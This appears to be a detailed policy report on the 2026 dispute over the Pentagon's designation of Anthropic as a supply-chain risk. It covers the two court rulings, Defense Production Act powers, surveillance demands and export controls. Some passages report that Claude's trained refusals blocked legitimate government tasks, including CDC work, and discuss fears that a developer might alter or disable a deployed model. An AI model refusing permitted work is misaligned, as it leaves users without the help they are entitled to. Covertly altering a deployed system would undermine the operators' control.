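- **27 February, the president.** Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help.
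- **27 February, the secretary.** About an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.
- **3 March.** Hegseth signed the formal designation, citing a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

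Civilian agencies reacted at once. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's post, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

Michael kept negotiating after the designation. The next day, 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI also won Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each in 2025. In February 2026, xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work.

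OpenAI announced a classified agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Its published terms allow use for all lawful purposes but refer to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and human control of weapons. OpenAI also planned to run the models in the cloud, with its own safety systems and cleared staff. Days later it added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater".

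Google reached a classified agreement in April. According to press reports, it covers any lawful government purpose. It also includes a statement that the models should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto a lawful operation.

In practice, the difference is who can change the limit. The Pentagon can weaken a clause that refers to its policy on autonomous weapons by revising the policy, unless the contract fixes the version in force on the day of signing. Anthropic's prohibitions would have stayed the same until the company agreed to change them, even if Congress had legalized the forbidden uses. Anthropic wanted this power to keep the limits in place, and the Pentagon objected to it.

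### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth's department designated Anthropic under two statutes. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March, but had to use separate courts because Congress sends disputes under the newer law straight to the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation that began in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
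| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise "subverting" a system | The same kinds of sabotage, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy or use |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

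Both statutes require the official to find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin had provisionally blocked the penalties in March. Her final decision covered Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under § 3252. She ruled for Anthropic on four main grounds.

1. **Retaliation.** The penalties violated the First Amendment. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for them, and that the government had not shown it would have imposed them anyway.
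2. **Due process.** The government damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work without first giving it notice or a hearing. Lin saw no emergency that could excuse this.
3. **The definition of a supply-chain risk.** Lin read § 3252 as aimed at covert acts and hacks. A company that openly insists on a contract term is not an adversary planning sabotage.
4. **Procedure.** The department's notices to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measures, although the statute requires it. Under the department's own rules, the risk assessment should have come from its intelligence under secretary. It came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

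The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but argued that everyone should have understood he could not have meant it. Lin replied that the order was unqualified and that Hegseth had never withdrawn it.

Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

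### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court supervision of how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

In September 2026, a D.C. Circuit majority upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" broadly. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, which can deny users a function they want. On this reading, the company's motives are irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

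The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It accepted that the Pentagon needed to move quickly and could therefore hear Anthropic's objections after excluding it. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, and Hegseth rejected the company's response on 3 June. On free speech, the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion.

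Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach", according to *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (Whitford, 2026). In her dissent she interpreted "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deceptive and subversive acts. In her view, Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. Because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, she did not need to decide the free-speech claim.

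Henderson's position, that Anthropic did not fall within the definition, matters for what happens next. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's widely used summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, wrongly reports that she argued the opposite. According to the same summary, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still listed as ongoing in mid-November. No decision on the petition had been reported by early December.

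The two rulings can both stand for now. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower § 3252, but held that it did not control the meaning of the 2018 law. Anthropic therefore remains barred from Pentagon work, both directly and through contractors. Other agencies may buy from it, and defence contractors may use Claude in work for their other customers.

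### Could Anthropic alter a deployed model?

Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The evidence in the California case firmly contradicts this claim, which would have been a strong reason to remove Claude if true.

Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or to a contractor. The Pentagon and the cloud provider then test it and decide whether to put it into use. After that the model does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which goes through testing and approval before it replaces the old one. The company had no technical means of enforcing even the two prohibitions once a model was on the Pentagon's systems.

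The government did not contest this account, and its position shifted. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in his second declaration, he discussed only the danger of updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

Updates are a harder problem, because a buyer might reasonably worry that the next version will refuse a lawful military task. Developers train large models rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and nobody can inspect a finished model and list everything it will do. Testers can try thousands of prompts and still miss one that the model would refuse. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a written set of values, which it calls a constitution.

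The Pentagon could protect itself by keeping the version it had tested, but it would then fall behind as the technology improved. This concern persuaded the D.C. Circuit majority, which wrote that the department cannot use systems "that remain trapped in amber".

But the same worry applies to every developer. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the Washington hearing, its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, described the issue as one of trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

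The government can argue that Anthropic's openness about its limits makes it less trustworthy, because a company with strong moral objections to some operations has a motive to shape its next model accordingly. Anthropic can answer that a company planning to tamper in secret would be unlikely to announce its objections first. Nothing in the California record shows that Anthropic had ever tampered with a model. However, the D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. The best-documented case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

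### A supplier with a say over operations

The government's better argument is that restrictions in the contract could leave a commander unsure whether the tools will be available for an operation. A prohibition on "mass surveillance" or "lethal autonomous warfare" leaves room for dispute about what it covers, and someone has to settle that dispute, perhaps with lives at risk. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

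Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to telephone the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. If that is accurate, no military planner could rely on the arrangement in an emergency. Lin noted that the offer covered only exceptions, and she found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other role in operational decisions. Her findings rebut the charge that the company wanted to approve operations generally, but they do little to help an officer who urgently needs an exception overnight.

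The Maduro episode is weaker evidence because, although an executive asked a contractor about Claude's use, the record shows no attempt to stop it. A supplier's questions after an operation can still make officials nervous about the next one, and the D.C. Circuit majority thought the resulting uncertainty was real.

All this gives the Pentagon a good reason not to buy from Anthropic on the company's terms, and even Lin accepted that the department can choose its vendors. But the Pentagon needs a further reason to label Anthropic a national security risk.

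### Why not simply buy elsewhere?

Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the D.C. Circuit that a department that distrusts Claude could just stop doing business with the company. The facts support him. Hegseth had said he had many other vendors, at least two of them had accepted his terms by the end of February, and Amodei had offered to help the department switch.

The government replied that it had to act quickly and that ending its own contracts would still leave Claude in products that contractors supplied.

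The claim of urgency fits poorly with what officials did. The department allowed up to 180 days to remove software that it described as an unacceptable threat, and Michael was still trying to sign a contract the day after the designation. The long phase-out does not prove that the fear was false, because replacing a working system takes time. But if the department could allow six months for removal, it could probably have spent a week hearing the company's side before acting.

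The point about contractors is stronger, because if the Pentagon had only stopped buying Claude, it could still have depended on Claude through a Palantir product. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to examining each contractor's use of the model. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with debarred companies, and that Michael's memo had not mentioned subcontractors. The Pentagon might also have added a contract clause barring models with restrictions on lawful military use. That would have taken longer, but it would have addressed the stated problem without calling an American company a security threat.

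Anthropic also pointed out that the government had contradicted itself. Within ten days, the government had threatened to compel the company to provide its services, as essential to national defence, declared the company a danger to national defence, and nearly agreed a new contract with it. By April the government was discussing uses for Mythos, and news reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying it.

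The contradiction weakens the claim that Anthropic was a likely saboteur, which is why it mattered so much under § 3252. It weakens the D.C. Circuit's theory less, because a military can fear depending on a supplier that might restrict a product precisely when it needs that product badly.

### Did the penalty punish speech?

The two courts examined many of the same events but disagreed about why the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on timing to conclude that "[t]he nub of this dispute was contractual", as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025. Talks continued after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The department acted only when Anthropic refused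 the contract term.

Lin instead started from the fact that the prohibitions had been in force for two years without any official calling them a security risk. Officials raised that concern only after the argument reached the newspapers. Michael's memo is the best evidence for her view. It lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons Anthropic's risk level rose, and a department worried only about a contract term would have had no need to mention the press. The government also told Lin that it would fear secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. She concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the penalties just by signing.

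That last inference is doubtful, because Hegseth offered that escape in a private meeting on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused. The ultimatum suggests that Hegseth wanted the term and was ready to punish Anthropic for withholding it, whatever the company said in public. But the press had covered the dispute for weeks by then, so anger at the publicity could have been a second motive.

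The different legal tests help explain the split. Lin required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech, while the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that the speech caused the exclusion. Because the evidence is so mixed, the side with the burden of proof is likely to lose under either test.

The courts were also judging different penalties. Excluding Claude from Pentagon systems is obviously linked to the disputed term, but banning it from housing and health agencies is not, nor is forbidding a defence contractor to use it for civilian customers. The president's and secretary's posts, which attacked "Leftwing nut jobs" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", are easier to read as punishment than the narrower exclusion that survived.

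### Pressure passed on through contractors

Anthropic had far more at risk than the $200 million Pentagon agreement, whose full value equals little more than 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. Before Lin's injunction, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, which is at least ten times the value of the agreement.

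Those figures come from Anthropic's own executives and assume that every penalty took effect, which the injunction prevented. The government pointed out that the company's revenue kept growing in the spring. Investors were not deterred either. Anthropic made a record stock-market debut in November, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling was still in force.

If the Pentagon aimed to make Anthropic accept the term, it has failed so far. The effect on other companies may last longer. Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, whichever developer replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, also objected that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain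 of their position. Almost every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on a broad reading of "manipulate" the Pentagon could bring the same charge against any of them, though the others are protected for now, mostly because they agreed to the term.

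## Orders to produce, assist or hand over data

A company can refuse a contract term and lose the sale, but a binding order removes that choice. American officials can issue such orders under two sets of powers. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct what a company supplies and whom it serves first. Surveillance and criminal-procedure laws let investigators demand data about a company's users, and sometimes technical help in getting it. Investigators use these powers every day. No president is publicly known to have used the Defense Production Act to make a developer supply a model on terms it had refused, though Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026.

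### What the Defense Production Act contains

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. The Act gave the president seven sets of powers, each in its own title, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress let four of them lapse in 1953, including the powers to requisition property and to cap prices and wages. Titles I, III and VII remain in force.

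Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, an official can attach a priority rating to a government contract, and the supplier must then fill that contract before its unrated work. The president can also require a company to accept a contract it is able to fill, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" among users. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes priority ratings as routine in defence purchasing, including for software, in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). Courts have hardly tested the other two powers. US administrations used them to ration metals in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but rarely in between.

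Title III funds production that the military needs through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for work under the Act since the 2020 financial year, and the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The definition of national defence has widened as the budget has grown. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the administration put some of the money into a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries.

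Title VII contains several smaller powers, including one to gather information from industry. President Biden used that power in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They had to disclose their training plans, their protections for the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which staff attack a model to find its weaknesses. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

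Biden's order required companies to tell the government about a model but did not require permission to release it. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication, the Act is unlikely to give a president a stable basis for mandatory vetting.

### Renewal

Most of the Act is temporary and will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts again. These provisions lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then revived them, first to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September. The latest extension is part of a stopgap spending law that the president signed on 2 September 2026. The Senate passed that law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Its clause on the Act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), changes the expiry date but not the president's powers.

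Four provisions of the Defense Production Act never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. One of them protects companies from damages claims over what they do to comply with an order under the act.

A longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, is pending. A House committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April. It would extend the law to September 2031 and narrow Title I. The president can now use a priority order whenever he "deems" it necessary or appropriate for national defence. Under the bill he would also need a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. In June, a member filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) to attach the bill to the annual defence act. The amendment would also limit controls on the civilian distribution of a material to one year, which could be extended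 by 180 days.

The new condition would restrain a president less than it seems to, because he declares national emergencies himself and dozens are in force at any time. But he would have to publicly name an emergency before giving an order to an AI developer, which a court could then examine.

The threat against Anthropic may have made the Act harder to renew. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using it as a weapon against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

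### Serving the government first

The government's powers under the Act depend on what it demands. Lawyers broadly agree that Title I covers a rated order from the Pentagon for a model that a developer already sells, on the usual terms, with the Pentagon's requests answered before anyone else's, because the government is only asking for priority access to an existing product.

The order could still set back a developer whose chips are all in use. The military's routine questions would barely affect other customers, but a demand for a large share of the company's computing power could delay the training of its next model. A developer that rents its hardware can pass the priority rating on to its cloud provider, which must then put that work first too. Commercial customers would have to wait, and the permanent liability provision would stop them from recovering damages for the delay.

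### Removing a contractual limit

If a developer forbids certain uses of its model, the Pentagon might order it to supply the same model without the prohibition. Hegseth probably threatened this kind of order. The order's legality depends on whether the prohibition is part of the product.

The government would argue that a service without the developer's limits is the same product, because the weights and capabilities stay the same and only the terms of sale change. To change those terms, officials could rely on the allocation power in the Defense Production Act, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The developer would answer that it sells a service with limits and has never offered it to anyone without them. The Act does not clearly authorise orders for things a company does not make. The Commerce Department's regulations let a supplier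 reject a rated order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms, unless the department directs otherwise.

James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, found that some agencies read the Act as covering products a company does not ordinarily make. He thought Congress would have had to write such a power into the law clearly. Courts apply a similar rule, the major questions doctrine, to doubt claims of vast authority that rest on vague wording. The Supreme Court had just used it against President Trump's emergency tariffs when Hegseth made his threat. However, the Act is openly a law for directing the economy, so a judge could hardly be surprised that it compels companies to act.

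Rozenshtein cites Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who said that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Two years earlier, Bullock's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) had listed the Act among the most promising existing powers for overseeing AI. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

Evidence from Anthropic's later lawsuit would help the government in a case under the Defense Production Act. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the commercial Claude has three layers of protection: training that shapes the model's behaviour, software that monitors for harmful activity and can intervene, and a usage policy that customers agree to. On the version for national security users, the monitoring software can only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.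 The usage policy for Pentagon work is "a purely contractual limit". That finding helped Anthropic show that it could not sabotage a military system, but it would also make it hard for the company to describe the limit as part of its product, because the limit exists only in a contract.

The Act also has a scarcity test. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and critical, and that the military cannot otherwise get enough without causing appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a condition on all of Title I, but the statute attaches it only to civilian distribution, so an order about one department's contract might escape it. If the test did apply, a developer could argue that a model is not scarce because copying it costs almost nothing, though that argument would be harder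 to make about the chips that run it.

### Retraining the model

In the most demanding version, the government orders the developer to train the refusals out of the model itself. The engineers would have to prepare new examples of acceptable behaviour, train on them, test the result and deliver a different set of weights, which looks much more like a new product. The government could point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item. But it would have to persuade a court that Congress meant those words to let a president redesign a company's product against its will, and it would probably fail.

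The order would be hard to enforce even if the government won. Wilful disobedience is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, so a developer would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. Title I expressly excludes employment contracts, so the president could order the company to retrain the model but could not order its engineers to stay and do the work. A judge would also struggle to tell a half-hearted effort from an honest failure, since even willing developers cannot fully predict how training will change a model.

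Hegseth might not have needed to win in court because, as Baker observed, just having a power available can be enough to get a result in talks. It was not enough with Anthropic, and Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the power in favour of the supply-chain designation.

### Would forced retraining be compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a web designer to create wedding sites for same-sex couples, because a custom site was her own expression.

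In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden (2026), then a law student at Cornell, applies that ruling to training. Anthropic's staff write Claude's constitution, then make many judgments about how to instil its values, such as whether the model refuses too often and when to stop training. He argues that the writing and the training are both expression, and that the weights are the finished work, like the website in the Colorado case. He concludes that an order to retrain Claude would compel Anthropic to create a work with values it rejects.

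His version differs from the argument about the model's answers that the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others made to the California court. If only the answers count as the company's speech, he notes, the government might force a developer to retrain a model and hand over the weights, then run the model itself. In a later brief, the free-speech group FIRE (2026) and its allies argued that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's design choices, including Claude's safeguards.

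There are good replies to this argument. The designer's websites would have gone to wedding guests, whereas a model on a classified network has no public audience that could mistake its output for the developer's opinion. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) the Supreme Court upheld a law that pressed universities to admit military recruiters, partly because nobody would mistake the recruiters' views for the universities' own. Training also changes what a system does, not just what it expresses. A targeting program that blocks a shot is more like a safety device than a form of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Court treated some algorithmic selection of posts as protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

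Özden concedes that his argument could make AI hard to regulate, since courts would apply their strictest test to any law about the values a developer trains into a model. He answers that legislators could regulate results instead. For example, a manufacturer could comply with a law against robots killing people by installing a hardware lock, but that would not satisfy a law against training robots to kill. He also fears that if courts reject his argument, Congress could require every model to support the president's policies.

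The argument applies better to an order to retrain a model than to the dispute that prompted it. Özden wrote in March that Anthropic could have satisfied the Pentagon only by rewriting Claude's values. The court later found that the disputed prohibitions were contract terms, and an order to delete a contract term compels much less expression than an order to retrain. Judge Lin decided the case on retaliation grounds and did not have to decide whether training is speech.

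### Seizure without Congress

A president who could not make a developer retrain its model might consider seizing the weights and having government engineers retrain it. The leading case on seizure is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to stop steel production and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and within eight weeks of the seizure the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the president.

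Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to take property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and found that neither granted it. The Defense Production Act contained a requisition power at the time, but the government had not met the conditions for using it and called the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis.

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential acts into three groups. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act. When Congress has been silent, his authority is uncertain and depends on the circumstances. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb", and he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him alone.

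The requisition power that Truman bypassed lapsed in 1953, so a president who seized a frontier developer today could not rely on it. The company would argue that Congress had deliberately withdrawn the power. Government lawyers could answer that Congress let the power lapse but did not forbid its use, which would put the seizure in Jackson's middle group, where the president's authority is uncertain. They could add that judges defer more during a real attack. Even a lawful seizure would require compensation under the Fifth Amendment. An order under Title I avoids most of these problems because Congress has authorised at least some compulsion under it, which gives officials a reason to describe any demand as a matter of priorities or allocation.

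### What investigators can demand

Orders for data have a firmer legal basis. People tell chatbots about their health, their work and occasionally crimes they have committed, and developers store much of this information. The main American legal tools for obtaining it differ in who approves them and what data they cover.

| Tool | Who approves it | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor or agency, usually without a judge | Basic account details, such as name, payment method and login times |
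| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | The content of stored conversations and files |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official, without a judge | Subscriber and billing records, but not content |
| Section 702 directive | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence, under rules that a secret court approves each year | Communications of foreigners abroad, including content |

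The statute behind the first two dates from 1986, and its categories suit email better than chatbots. In practice, police treat a conversation with a model as content and get a warrant. In an unusual case that became public in October 2025, Homeland Security investigators started with prompts and looked for the user. A suspect had described some of his ChatGPT prompts to an undercover agent, and the investigators used a warrant to ask OpenAI for records about whoever had typed them.

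Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which dates from 2008, lets agencies direct American providers to hand over the communications of non-Americans outside the country without a warrant for each target. Agencies cannot target Americans this way, but they collect Americans' messages to foreign targets, and the FBI can search these afterwards. In April 2024 an amendment to require a warrant for such searches failed in the House on a tied vote. Congress then renewed the section until April 2026 and widened it to cover other companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, plausibly including data-centre operators. Directives already in force when the section expires can continue until a secret court's yearly approval runs out.

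Storing data abroad gives little protection from an American order. Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and the dispute had reached the Supreme Court when Congress settled it with the CLOUD Act of 2018. Under that law, a provider subject to American jurisdiction must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the servers are, so European governments worry about relying on American cloud providers. A provider can ask a judge to weigh a conflict with foreign law, but the grounds are narrow.

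### Secrecy and the published numbers

Many of these orders forbid the company to tell the user. The FBI can attach a gag to a national security letter, and the company can make the FBI justify the gag before a judge. Courts can add secrecy orders to warrants and subpoenas. When Microsoft challenged the practice in 2016, it had received about 2,600 secrecy orders in 18 months, and roughly two-thirds had no end date. The Justice Department responded by telling prosecutors to seek orders of a year or less in most cases, and Microsoft dropped the suit.

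OpenAI and Anthropic both publish counts of government requests. For the first half of 2025, OpenAI reported roughly 120 requests for account information and fewer than 30 for the content of conversations, which are small numbers for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Google, whose services are older and more familiar to the police, receives well over 100,000 requests every six months. One request can cover several accounts, and companies are allowed to report national security demands only in broad bands, such as 0 to 249, which does not show whether a company received any.

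A developer can reduce the data it has to hand over by storing less. Some business customers pay for the provider to delete their prompts almost immediately. But courts can stop a developer from deleting data. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the order applied until September.

### Yahoo and Apple

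Yahoo made the best-known attempt to resist a secret demand. In 2007 it refused to comply with directives under a temporary law that preceded Section 702, arguing that searching its customers' messages without warrants violated the Fourth Amendment. The secret surveillance court ruled against it in April 2008. The government then asked for fines of $250,000 a day, and Yahoo began to comply while it appealed. In August the appeals court upheld the directives, holding that surveillance of foreign powers for national security did not require a warrant. The public did not learn of Yahoo's role until 2013.

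The court agreed with Yahoo on one point, that a provider could argue for its customers' constitutional rights. This matters because customers who do not know about the surveillance cannot sue over it themselves.

In 2016, a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple had already supplied the data it held in its cloud, but the order required it to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode without triggering the phone's defences. The judge acted under the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders that support their other powers. Apple refused, arguing that Congress had given courts no such power, that the tool would endanger other phones, and that making engineers write code was compelled speech. The FBI withdrew its request in March after an outside party unlocked the phone,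 so no higher court ruled on the dispute.

In a separate case in Brooklyn, a judge refused a similar request because Congress had chosen not to grant the authority. Rozenshtein considers the iPhone cases the closest analogy to forced retraining, but notes that the government would start from a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly grants a power to compel.

### Britain's order to Apple

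Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to provide data. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company is not allowed to disclose that it has received one.

In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple a notice covering Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups so that Apple cannot read them. The notice reportedly applied to users worldwide. Apple withdrew the setting from British customers in February and challenged the notice before the tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal refused the government's request to keep the existence of the case secret.

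American officials objected to a foreign government weakening the security of Americans' data. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the press reported that Britain had issued a new notice in September, limited to British users. Apple did not restore the setting in Britain that year.

Britain did not get the worldwide access it wanted, but Apple's refusal to build a back door left British customers with ordinary backups, which Apple can open when it receives a valid order. American diplomacy seems to have protected foreign users more than the legal challenge did. A smaller company, or one on bad terms with the US government, could not count on that help.

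AI developers are less able to use Apple's kind of defence. Apple could design backups that it could not read, but a model has to process a prompt in readable form to answer it. Some companies run models on sealed hardware that their own staff cannot access. Most chatbot providers, however, still hold conversations that they can open, so an investigator with a valid order can obtain them without anyone having to write new software.

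### Are firms a check on surveillance?

Long before the Anthropic dispute, Rozenshtein argued in a 2018 article, *Surveillance Intermediaries*, that the large technology companies standing between the government and people's data constrain surveillance. They insist on proper procedure, go to court, design products that limit what they can hand over, lobby, and take their case to the public. A suspect rarely knows about a secret order, but the company that receives it does, and it has good lawyers and sees many similar orders. By resisting, the company can bring to a judge's or Congress's attention a doubtful practice that they would otherwise not have heard of.

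The objection is that companies resist government demands when doing so helps their business. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, technology companies feared losing foreign customers and became more combative. AT&T, whose business depended less on such customers, had cooperated with the NSA so readily that the agency praised its willingness to help in internal documents. Apple fought the FBI in 2016 but moved its Chinese users' cloud data to a state-backed company in China in 2018, because Chinese law required it and the market was too valuable to leave.

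A legal argument can be sound even if a company makes it for commercial reasons. The court in Yahoo's case had to answer the Fourth Amendment question whatever the company hoped to gain by raising it. But companies also choose which cases to fight for commercial reasons, so they may not defend users whose privacy earns them nothing. They also have no electoral mandate to decide which investigations should be difficult.

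Customers will confide less in a chatbot if they think the police can read their conversations, which gives AI developers a reason to resist broad demands for data. But the same companies may also need an export licence or a government contract, which gives them a reason to comply. Developers also volunteer information. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that its staff review conversations in which users appear to plan violence against others, and may refer imminent threats to the police.

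Anthropic's prohibition on mass surveillance of Americans was a different kind of check from the one Rozenshtein described in 2018, because the company did not hold the data and would not have seen the searches. An agency that had already gathered or bought the records wanted a model to analyse them, and only a contract term prevented this. Other developers accepted the Pentagon's terms, and an order under Title I might have removed Anthropic's prohibition without any court considering whether the surveillance itself was lawful.

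## Export controls on models and chips

Export controls stop a company from supplying something to foreigners without the government's permission, whereas an order under the Defense Production Act makes a company supply something. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which then took its two newest models offline worldwide for more than two weeks. The administration has also let Nvidia and AMD sell restricted chips to China in return for a share of the money from those sales.

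### How a licence requirement works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. For some combinations, BIS presumes it will refuse a licence, which in practice amounts to a ban. The controls also apply to foreign-made products that contain more than a minimal share of American content, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

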